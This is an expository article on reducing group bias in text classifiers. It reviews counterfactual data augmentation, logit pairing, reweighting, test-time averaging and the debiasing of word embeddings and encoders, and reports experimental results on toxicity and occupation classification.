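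Görge and colleagues gave the language model narrower tasks. Their program finds the words to replace. In 80% of cases, the model chooses a suitable substitute from a list, and in the rest, the program picks one at random for variety. The model then checks the finished sentence for grammatical and factual errors. To avoid creating false statements about history, the program skips sentences that contain years or certain political or historical keywords. This rule is sensible for encyclopedia articles, but it would exclude many of the comments that a news site's toxicity filter has to classify.

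### Which copies may keep their label

CDA assumes that the right label stays the same when the group changes, which is false for asymmetric counterfactuals. If the toxic comment "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight" and keeps its label, the training set contains a harmless comment marked as toxic. The reverse swap would train the filter to treat the insult as harmless. The same problem arises when a comment relies on a stereotype about one group or attacks a particularly vulnerable one.

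Garg and colleagues proposed restricting swaps to non-toxic texts. If a comment is toxic only because it names a certain group, most replacements will make it harmless, so its copies will usually have the wrong label. Most replacements in a harmless comment will leave it harmless, with exceptions such as a comment about "black power" that becomes one about "white power".

Garg and colleagues tried the restriction with a training method that penalises a classifier for scoring a text and its copy differently. They applied the penalty only to harmless comments, but this did not preserve the score differences for insults. The average gap between toxic comments and their copies also fell, from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned nearly identical embeddings for the identity terms, and it used them in toxic comments too.

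Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, filtered the copies by likelihood instead. In a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" would preserve the meaning, but "women" would not. To detect such differences automatically, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the log-likelihood of each version:

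log P(*x*) = Σᵢ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₀, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how well GPT-2 predicts a word from the words before it. The filter keeps a copy only if the copy is at least as likely as the original. So a post that fits its original group better than any other has no copies.

To check the filter, the researchers took 500 posts for which GPT-2 had ranked the original group highest, hid the group and tried to identify it themselves from four options. They were right 75% of the time, so these posts contained clues to the group. But when they chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's meaning, they agreed with the filter only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

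The filter may also discard useful copies. GPT-2 associates Muslims with terrorism, so it might reject a copy of "Muslims condemned the bombing" that replaces "Muslims" with another religious group, although the label would still be right. Dropping such copies would leave the association in the training data. In Dutch, the filter accepted ungrammatical sentences and a phrase about coming out as "young". Bauer and colleagues also used GPT-2 for Dutch, and its training on mostly English text may explain the errors.

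### Blindness

Instead of writing copies, a developer can use blindness, which replaces every listed identity term with the same token, such as IDENTITY, in the training texts and in every text the classifier later receives. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become the same input, so the counterfactual gap for the listed terms is zero.

But equal scores can still be wrong. In Garg and colleagues' test, both sentences scored 0.61 for toxicity, as did the versions with "Jewish" and "Muslim", so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag all four harmless sentences. The token had picked up the bad associations of all the terms it replaced. Blindness also removes the difference between "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", and it does nothing about proxies or terms missing from the list. For terms left off the list, the average gap was 0.090 with blindness and 0.091 without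 it.

The effect on real errors was mixed. The average gap in false positive rate between identity terms fell from 8.4 to 3.9 percentage points, but the average gap in true positive rate rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a separate token for each category, such as gender or the names of public figures, so that the classifier still receives the category of each hidden term. They advise against relying on blindness alone, because it removes useful information. When they tested blindness on a hate speech dataset, the share of hateful posts the classifier caught fell from 83.7% to 73.2%, while the share of harmless posts it recognised rose from 66.5% to 74.9%. AUC fell only from 0.828 to 0.813, so much of this change was a general shift towards lower scores, which a lower threshold could partly reverse.

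## What training on counterfactual copies achieves

Training on counterfactual copies makes a classifier less sensitive to the identity terms swapped in training. It does much less to narrow the group gap, the difference in error rates between groups on real texts. Few early studies measured this gap. When Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2024, they found only one study of text classifiers, by Garg and colleagues, that had measured both the gap and sensitivity to identity terms.

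### Swapping gender in sexist tweets

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) used 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. The dataset's creators had searched Twitter for terms such as "feminazi", so words for women appeared mostly in sexist tweets. Classifiers trained on these tweets classified "You are a good woman" as sexist.

The researchers trained three neural networks: a convolutional network, which responds to short sequences of words; a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the words in order; and a GRU with attention, which processes them in both directions and gives some words more weight than others. They augmented the data by swapping male and female terms in the tweets, using word pairs from Zhao and colleagues.

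They also tried two other methods, alone and in combination with swapping. In one, they started from word embeddings that other researchers had debiased, a technique the next section explains. In the other, they trained first on 60,000 tweets from the Founta dataset, which showed little gender bias, and then on the sexist tweets.

The test consisted of 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender. With two groups of equal size, the false positive equality difference (FPED) is the gap in false positive rate (FPR) between sentences about women and sentences about men, and the false negative equality difference (FNED) is the gap in false negative rate. All results are averages of ten runs.

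| Network | Method | AUC, real tweets | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| Convolutional | Swapping | 0.898 | 0.676 | 0.164 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional | Swapping, debiased embeddings | 0.895 | 0.647 | 0.157 | 0.096 |
| GRU | None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| GRU | Swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| GRU | Swapping, debiased embeddings | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
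| GRU with attention | None | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |
| GRU with attention | Swapping | 0.879 | 0.667 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| GRU with attention | All three methods | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

Swapping narrowed both gaps in every network and lowered AUC on real tweets by about one point. The size of the effect varied a lot. The FPR gap fell from 26 to 10 points in the convolutional network and from 25 to 4 in the plain GRU.

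Park and colleagues report their largest reduction, 98%, in the FNED of the GRU with swapping and debiased embeddings, where the FPED fell by 89%. Swapping accounted for most of this, as it reduced the FNED by 85% and the FPED by 84% on its own. Debiased embeddings without swapping increased the FPED in all three networks.

This GRU made frequent errors, at almost equal rates for the two genders. Its AUC on the templates was 0.667, compared with 0.5 for random scores. The researchers set the threshold so that false positives and false negatives were equally common. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this means the classifier got about 38% of sentences wrong. The GRU with attention and all three methods had slightly larger gaps between the genders but an AUC of 0.912, which by the same estimate means about 17% wrong. Its AUC on real tweets fell by 3.5 points, the largest loss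 for that network.

Better data helped more than any of these methods. Networks trained only on the 60,000 tweets from the Founta dataset, with ordinary pretrained embeddings and no swapping, had gaps under 4 points and an AUC of at least 0.995 on the templates. Park and colleagues suggest that this dataset is less biased because it is larger, more balanced and more systematically collected.

Because the bias test used only templates, the experiment leaves open whether swapping also narrowed the gap on real tweets.

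### Penalising different scores for a text and its copy

Augmentation encourages equal scores only indirectly, by giving a text and its copy the same label. Garg and colleagues compared it with counterfactual logit pairing, which adds a penalty to the loss whenever the two scores differ. If *g*(*x*) is the logit of the score *f*(*x*), the total loss is

Σ *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ average of |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)| over all *x′* in Φ(*x*)

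where *J* is the ordinary classification loss, Φ(*x*) is the set of copies and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, the researchers drew one random copy of each text during training instead of averaging over all of them.

Suppose a network gives the harmless comment "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and the copy with "straight" a score of 0.02. The logits, 3.9 and −3.9, differ by 7.8. The ordinary loss on the original comment is 3.9. The penalty is λ times the difference in logits, so it adds 0.4 with λ = 0.05 and 39 with λ = 5. With the larger λ, training reduces the loss mainly by bringing the two scores together.

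The team trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested them on comments from another forum. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 15 others to see whether the effect would extend to new terms. The counterfactual gaps below are again for short harmless comments. The last two columns give the average difference in error rates between comments with different identity terms, in percentage points.

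| Method | Counterfactual gap, training terms | Counterfactual gap, held-out terms | FPR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

Augmentation reduced the counterfactual gap by only 9%, and on harmless template sentences the gap grew from 0.180 to 0.226. Augmentation lowered the score for "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.82, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still remove the sentence. Strong pairing gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.14.

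Neither method reduced the gap much for terms outside the training list. Even the strongest pairing reduced it by only a sixth, so a group that a developer leaves off the list will probably benefit little.

Pairing had mixed effects on real errors. With λ of 1 or more, the FPR gap halved but the gap in true positive rate (TPR) widened. Overall AUC did not reflect these changes, staying between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. The mild penalty, λ = 0.05, was the only setting that narrowed all four gaps, though it left half of the counterfactual gap in place.

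To find out why strong pairing led to more missed abuse, the researchers looked at toxic comments containing identity terms. The network with λ = 5 missed 83 that the untreated network had caught, and caught 20 that the untreated network had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, and a classifier trained to ignore identity terms will naturally miss such comments. Some of the other 56 misses may come from a general shift towards lower scores, since all the networks used the same threshold of 0.5.

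### A replication with stronger augmentation

Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, repeated the experiment at Carleton College. The original test comments were private, so they used Civil Comments instead. They also had to choose how many copies to add, because the original paper does not specify it. Their main version added every possible copy, which gave each comment with a training term 34 copies. The table shows the counterfactual gaps on harmless comments:

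| Method | Training terms | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Augmentation, one random copy | 0.056 | 0.161 |
| Augmentation, all copies | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

Augmentation with all copies reduced the gap for training terms by 62%, almost as much as the strongest pairing. With one copy per comment, it reduced the gap by 12%, close to the 9% in the original study. Garg's team may therefore have added only a few copies, which would explain why augmentation looked so weak. But using all copies also adds more of the wrong labels that asymmetric counterfactuals produce.

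Pairing's apparent improvement on held-out terms is misleading here. Zeng and colleagues found that with a high λ the network labelled most comments harmless, and when nearly all scores are close to zero, swapping a term can hardly change them. The true positive rate fell much more steeply than in the original study, and the researchers question whether pairing works on other datasets. They suspect the change of data made the problem worse, since they trained on Wikipedia comments and tested on comments from news sites. A developer who uses pairing should therefore raise λ gradually and check after each step how much abuse the classifier still catches.

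### Biographies, with both gaps measured

Chen and colleagues compared augmentation with rebalancing on BiasBios, the collection of biographies from 28 occupations. They fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and ALBERT, on about 256,000 biographies and tested them on 98,000. They made the counterfactual copies by swapping pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Ms" and "Mrs". For reweighting, they used Kamiran and Calders's weights.

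The group gap is again the difference in TPR between women and men. The counterfactual gap is the difference in TPR between female and male versions of every biography in an occupation. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps over occupations for ALBERT, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Group gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 7.85 | 2.57 |
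| Augmentation | 95.5% | 7.27 | 0.21 |
| Oversampling | 95.5% | 6.43 | 1.59 |
| Undersampling | 94.8% | 5.60 | 0.53 |
| Reweighting | 95.3% | 4.27 | 0.39 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | 95.4% | 5.40 | 0.13 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | 94.7% | 4.97 | 0.17 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 95.4% | 4.30 | 0.14 |

Chen's team got higher accuracy and smaller gaps than Han and colleagues did on the same dataset, partly because Chen's team kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the name of the occupation. This left the encoder more information about the person's work.

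Augmentation removed 92% of the counterfactual gap but only 7% of the group gap, a drop of 0.6 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs. With BERT the group gap fell somewhat more, from 7.5 to 6.5 points, but the variation between runs was over a point. Reweighting almost halved the group gap in ALBERT and removed 85% of the counterfactual gap, without any rewritten texts.

Combining counterfactual copies with reweighting gave about the same group gap as reweighting alone, but a smaller counterfactual gap. The copies were more useful with resampling, reducing the group gap by a further 11% to 16%. For a developer who already has group labels, reweighting is the better place to start, because it addresses both gaps and needs no word list.

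The researchers also tested Zari, a version of ALBERT pretrained with gender-swapped text. After ordinary fine-tuning, its group gap was 8.4 points and its counterfactual gap was 2.8, both slightly worse than for standard ALBERT. Adding copies to the fine-tuning data reduced the counterfactual gap to 0.2. Using copies only in pretraining did not reduce either gap, probably because fine-tuning on skewed biographies restores the association.

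### Why the group gap remains

Adding a copy of every biography leaves words outside the swap list as strongly linked to occupation as before. Suppose a dataset contains biographies of 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women, and 1,000 surgeons, 150 of them women. The swap list covers only pronouns and titles, and "mother" occurs in 20% of women's biographies and 4% of men's, whatever their occupation.

| | Nurses whose biography contains "mother" | Surgeons whose biography contains "mother" |
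|---|---|---|
| Original data | 184 of 1,000 (18.4%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |
| With a copy of every text | 368 of 2,000 (18.4%) | 128 of 2,000 (6.4%) |
| After reweighting | 12.4% | 12.4% |

In the original data, the word "mother" multiplies the odds that someone is a nurse rather than a surgeon by 2.9. The copies double every count, so the ratio stays at 2.9, and a classifier will still use the word. After reweighting, women make up 52.5% of both occupations by weight, and "mother" no longer distinguishes between them. In real biographies, women and men in the same occupation may also describe different work, which may be one reason why reweighting left a gap of more than 4 points.

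A test with a simpler classifier supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a bag-of-words logistic regression and multiplied the weights of the gendered words by factors from −3 to 3. Larger factors generally widened both gaps, and negative factors reversed their direction, so both measures respond to gendered words. At a factor of zero, most occupations still had a group gap, which can come only from other words in the biographies.

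The two gaps can even point in opposite directions. With its weights unchanged, the bag-of-words classifier had these gaps, where a positive number means a higher TPR for women:

| Occupation | Group gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 points | +0.8 points |
| Physician | +10.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Pastor | +1.3 points | −8.8 points |

The classifier recognised female physicians much more often than male ones, although the pronouns slightly favoured men. Neutralising the pronouns would therefore slightly widen that gap. For pastors, the pronouns put women at a clear disadvantage, but other words in women's biographies made up for it. Neutralising the pronouns would therefore make the classifier recognise female pastors even more often relative to male ones.

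### Combining copies with weights on toxic comments

The same team also fine-tuned BERT on 42,500 comments from Civil Comments that mentioned women or men. Without treatment, the gaps were small. Positive numbers in the table mean the rate was higher for comments about women, and all figures are percentage points averaged over five runs.

| Method | TPR, group gap | TPR, counterfactual gap | Flagging rate, group gap | Flagging rate, counterfactual gap |
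|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.77 | 2.33 | −2.79 | 0.89 |
| Augmentation | −2.62 | 0.36 | −3.02 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting | 2.09 | 4.92 | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 0.56 | 1.08 | −1.76 | 0.33 |

Augmentation again narrowed the counterfactual gaps and left the group gaps nearly unchanged. But reweighting did worse than it had on the biographies. It doubled the counterfactual gap and reversed the TPR gap, so that BERT now caught more of the abuse in comments about women than in comments about men. In the training data, 10.0% of comments about women were toxic, compared with 12.1% of those about men. Reweighting evens out these shares, which raises the scores of comments about women and so leads BERT to catch more of the abuse in them.

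The two methods partly offset each other, and the combination had the smallest TPR gap between groups. That gap was 0.56 points but varied by 1.27 points between runs, so the true gap could easily be zero. If the same share of each group's comments is toxic in the test data as in the training data, a perfect classifier would have a flagging-rate gap of −2.1 points. The change from −2.79 to −1.44 would then overshoot the correct value.

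How to combine the methods depended on the dataset. For biographies, Chen and colleagues gave each copy the same weight as its original. For comments, this left a larger gap in flagging rates, possibly because many comments mention both women and men. The researchers tried three ways of weighting the copies, chose a weight of 1 for each copy, and reported the results for that version. So a developer who repeats the procedure on new data may see a smaller benefit.

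### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments on race support the finding that the two gaps can move in opposite directions. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues augmented comments about black and white people with counterfactual copies. BERT's counterfactual gap fell by 84%, but the differences between the groups in both error rates grew.

A Dutch experiment seems at first to contradict this. Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned a Dutch version of BERT on copies of hate speech posts, using four methods to make the copies. They then measured fairness on 2,890 sentences, built by inserting 85 group terms into 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates. Depending on the method, the largest difference in TPR or FPR between groups fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36, and the difference in flagging rates fell from 0.38 to between 0.06 and 0.18.

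These are group measures, but on these templates they work much like counterfactual ones, because every group term appears in the same 34 sentences and the texts contain no proxies that could sustain a gap. The results are compatible with those of Chen's team, but they do not show what happened to the gap on real posts.

The Dutch counterfactual results also differed between harmless and toxic sentences. The gap fell from 0.36 to almost zero on harmless templates but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies added noise to the training data. A general shift towards milder labels may also have contributed. On real posts, the classifier recognised about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and between 81% and 84% of acceptable ones, up from 72%. After such a shift, harmless templates are well below the threshold for every group,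 but some toxic ones are so close to it that the group term determines the label.

### Averaging over copies at prediction time

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still use counterfactual copies. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have a second language model rewrite each new text once for every group. The classifier scores all the versions, and the final score is their weighted average:

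*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ *M*(*x*ₛ)

*M* is the classifier's score, *x*ₛ is the text rewritten for group *s*, and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1. If the rewriting changes only the group and the weights are fixed, a woman's biography and the same biography about a man get the same final score, because each final score averages the classifier's scores for the same two versions.

The simplest choice is to weight the male and female versions of a text equally. This keeps texts in the right order but distorts the probabilities. Suppose 95% of attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of paralegals are women. Under the researchers' assumptions, male wording multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 19, and female wording divides them by 19. If the rest of a biography gives an 80% probability of "attorney", the male version scores 0.99 and the female version 0.17. Their average is 0.58, which is too low,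 but any biography with stronger evidence for "attorney" still gets a higher average.

To correct the probabilities, Matton and colleagues also tried weighting each version by the likelihood the language model assigns to its text. This assumes the model has learned how often each gender occurs with each kind of work, which is more plausible if it was fine-tuned to predict the whole text and not just the label.

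They tested the method on biographies of attorneys and paralegals, using six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the training data, 95% of the people in one occupation had the same gender, and 95% of those in the other had the opposite one. In the 582 test biographies, the researchers reversed this pattern. Claude Opus rewrote the texts. The table shows the average AUC:

| Method | Fine-tuned on text and label | Fine-tuned on label only |
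|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Average with weights from the model | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Training on balanced data instead | 0.938 | 0.945 |

Without the copies, the models ranked the occupations in the wrong order more than half the time because they relied on gender. Averaging brought their performance close to that of models trained on balanced data. For the same models without fine-tuning, AUC rose only from 0.762 to 0.792, presumably because they already relied less on gender.

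The experiment covers only two occupations with an extreme skew, and AUC over all biographies does not measure whether errors were equal for women and men. The method also adds computation to every prediction, since another model must rewrite the text and the classifier must score each version. The added computation may be acceptable for sorting a few hundred CVs, but it would be substantial for a site that checks millions of comments.

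## Removing bias from word embeddings and pretrained encoders

Counterfactual copies change the texts a classifier learns from. A developer can also change the embeddings, which associate groups with other words even before the classifier is trained on labelled texts. Researchers first tried to remove these associations from embeddings of single words and later from encoders such as BERT. Their methods weaken the associations they target, but in most experiments the classifiers had about the same gaps between groups as before.

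### How word embeddings pick up stereotypes

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe calculate a word's embedding from the words near it in a large body of text, so two words can have similar embeddings even if they rarely appear together. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people often leave common assumptions unsaid. The embedding of "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", because it depends on all the contexts in which the word appears.

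The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on this measure. It compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, with two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For each target word *w*, the association is

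*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

and the effect size is

*d* = (average of *s* over *X* − average of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all target words

With two target sets of equal size, *d* lies between −2 and 2. To test significance, the researchers calculate how often randomly dividing the target words would give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

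In one test, *X* was eight male names, *Y* eight female names, *A* words about careers and *B* words about family. GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text gave an effect size of 1.81, so the male names were much closer to "salary" and "office" and the female names to "wedding" and "children". In two further tests, compared with words for men, words for women were closer to the arts than to mathematics (effect size 1.06) or science (1.24).

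Some of these associations reflect facts. Across 50 occupations, how strongly an occupation's name was associated with words for women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. A CV sorter built on such embeddings would start with the information that surgeons are usually men. Caliskan and colleagues also describe how a racial association could affect a simple sentiment classifier that scores a film review by adding up how pleasant each word is, judging by its embedding. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, so the same review would score higher if the actors had European American names.

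### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, which have 300 numbers per word. Arithmetic with these embeddings can solve analogies. It correctly completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Their method for removing such stereotypes, hard debiasing, has three steps:

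1. Find the gender direction *g*. The researchers took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the pairs mainly differ. One pair would be unreliable, because a word like "man" has other uses, as in "oh man!".
2. Neutralize every word that is not gendered by definition, by subtracting its component along *g* and rescaling the result to length 1.
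3. Equalize pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that they differ only in gender and every neutralized word is equally close to both.

In the second step, the new embedding of a word *w* is

*w′* = (*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*‖

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the gender direction is (1, 0), and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The component along the gender direction is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1).

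For the third step, let *ν* be the average of the pair without its gender component. The two words become

*ν* + √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g* and *ν* − √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g*

Suppose "grandmother" is (0.8, 0.6) and "grandfather" is (−0.96, 0.28), where the first coordinate is the gender component. The word "babysit", neutralized to (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.6 with "grandmother" and 0.28 with "grandfather", so it is still closer to "grandmother". Averaging the pair and removing the gender component gives (0, 0.44). Equalizing therefore moves the pair to (0.90, 0.44) and (−0.90, 0.44), and "babysit" now has a cosine of 0.44 with both.

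Someone has to decide which words are gendered by definition. The team picked 218 using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 out of three million words and phrases. They neutralized the rest.

To test the result, they generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowdworkers. Most workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points, so the embeddings lost little of their general usefulness.

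### What hard debiasing leaves behind

Gender also affects how close gender-neutral words are to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. In the original embeddings, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the occupations closest to "softball", but they did not measure the effect across the vocabulary.

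In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in the last number of each embedding so that a developer can drop that number. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and ranked the rest by the component of each word's original embedding along the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she".

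In the first test, a clustering program sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups by similarity, without any information about gender. In the second, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both. The third test counted how many of a profession's nearest neighbours were male-associated words, and correlated this number with the profession's original gender association.

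| Test | Hard debiasing: before | After | GN-GloVe: standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers gender association | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

A third number in the example shows how the association survives. Suppose it represents other contexts that stereotypically female occupations share, such as mentions of helping people, with negative values for stereotypically male ones:

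| Word | Original embedding | After neutralizing |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| surgeon | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, 0.48, −0.64) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

The gender component is now zero for all four words, and each is equally close to "she" and "he" if that pair has been equalized. But "nurse" and "receptionist" still have a cosine of 0.96, down from 0.97, and so do "surgeon" and "captain". The cosine of "nurse" and "captain" is 0. A program can recover each word's original gender association from the sign of the third number.

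A classifier trained on skewed CVs could use that number as a proxy for gender. Gonen and Goldberg think such proxies are a more likely source of discrimination than the link between an occupation and "she". But they tested the words with the strongest associations and did not build a CV sorter, so their results show only that the information is available.

### Bias in the embeddings and bias in the decisions

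WEAT is an intrinsic measure, applied to the embeddings themselves, while extrinsic measures, such as the gap in true positive rate (TPR), are applied to a finished classifier's decisions. Debiasing embeddings makes sense as a way to improve a classifier only if changes in intrinsic measures lead to changes in extrinsic ones. Park and colleagues' experiment with sexist tweets had already given reason to doubt that they do, because debiased embeddings on their own widened the gap in false positive rate (FPR).

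Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption on hundreds of models. They trained word2vec embeddings and fastText embeddings, which also use fragments of words, and made them more or less biased in two ways. Before training, they removed up to 5% of the sentences from the text, choosing ones that either fitted or contradicted stereotypes. After training, they moved the embeddings of pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart.

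They used each set of embeddings to train models for two tasks: detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. They then compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the models' gaps in TPR and precision between groups.

WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with the gaps across tasks, languages and types of embedding. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive when the models used word2vec, but not significant when they used fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT and the TPR gap were positively correlated when the researchers modified the embeddings and negatively correlated when they changed the training text, so there was no overall correlation. The choice of embedding program also mattered more than one would expect from a WEAT score. With unmodified fastText embeddings, precision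 was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

The team did not test hard debiasing. They expected it to change WEAT scores without affecting classifiers, because it leaves a word's neighbours largely the same. They instead chose methods that change words' positions in the embedding space more thoroughly.

Part of the mismatch may arise because WEAT's standard word lists cover careers, family, science and the arts, which may have little to do with how people abuse women on Twitter. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists drawn from each task's test data. The correlations were moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. Coreference tests measure directly whether a model links "she" to an occupation,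 which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas the label in hate speech detection depends on many other words.

The texts used for an intrinsic measure also affect how strongly it correlates with gaps in models' decisions. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure that had correlated strongly with those gaps when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When they calculated the measure on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the gaps. A good WEAT score, or a published score for an encoder, therefore cannot replace a test of the finished classifier.

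### Adapting the methods to encoders

An encoder gives "nurse" a different embedding in every sentence, so there is no single embedding to correct. Sent-Debias, from 2020, extends the approach of Bolukbasi and colleagues to sentences. It compares the embeddings of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", finds the main directions *v*ⱼ in which they differ, and subtracts those components from every embedding *h*:

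*h′* = *h* − Σ (*h*·*v*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ

Context-Debias, from 2021, changes the encoder's weights instead. It continues training the encoder until the embeddings of stereotyped words are nearly at right angles to those of gendered words, and it penalizes large changes from the original encoder.

A third approach is to pretrain the encoder, or continue its pretraining, on text with swapped gender terms. Retraining a whole encoder takes a lot of computation, so one method, ADELE, trains only small added layers called adapters. An adapter compresses the encoder's numbers into a shorter list, expands them again and adds the result to the layer's output (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025). The compression is meant to make the adapter discard irrelevant information, which in gender-swapped text includes gender. Pérez-Peralta et al. include ADELE and Sent-Debias in their Python package, *FairLangProc*.

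All these methods act before the encoder learns its task. Fine-tuning on skewed texts can then restore the association, which probably happened when Chen and colleagues tested Zari, the version of ALBERT pretrained on swapped text.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested how much of a classifier's bias comes from pretraining. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise occupations in BiasBios, with names and pronouns removed, and to detect toxicity in Dixon and colleagues' dataset of Wikipedia comments. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly RoBERTa associated "she" and "he" with each occupation, and how negative its completions were for sentences about each identity group. Afterwards, they compared the occupation classifier's true positive rates for women and men, and the toxicity classifier's false positive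 rates for comments with different identity terms.

On the biographies, Sent-Debias reduced the associations as intended, but the gaps stayed nearly the same. RoBERTa remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even when the team applied the correction at up to 50 times its normal strength, the gaps for the 28 occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the untreated model.

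A more drastic test trained the model from random weights, with no pretraining. Accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of gaps was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The labelled biographies alone were therefore enough to produce these gaps.

A statistical analysis of all the biography models gave the same result. If the share of women in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's TPR to men's was 6.5% higher. Removing as much of the pretrained association as Sent-Debias had removed for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. Pretrained associations mattered more for the comments than for the biographies. If the share of toxic comments among those with a given term was 10% higher, the FPR was 6.3% higher, and a large increase in negative associations corresponded to a 3.7% higher FPR.

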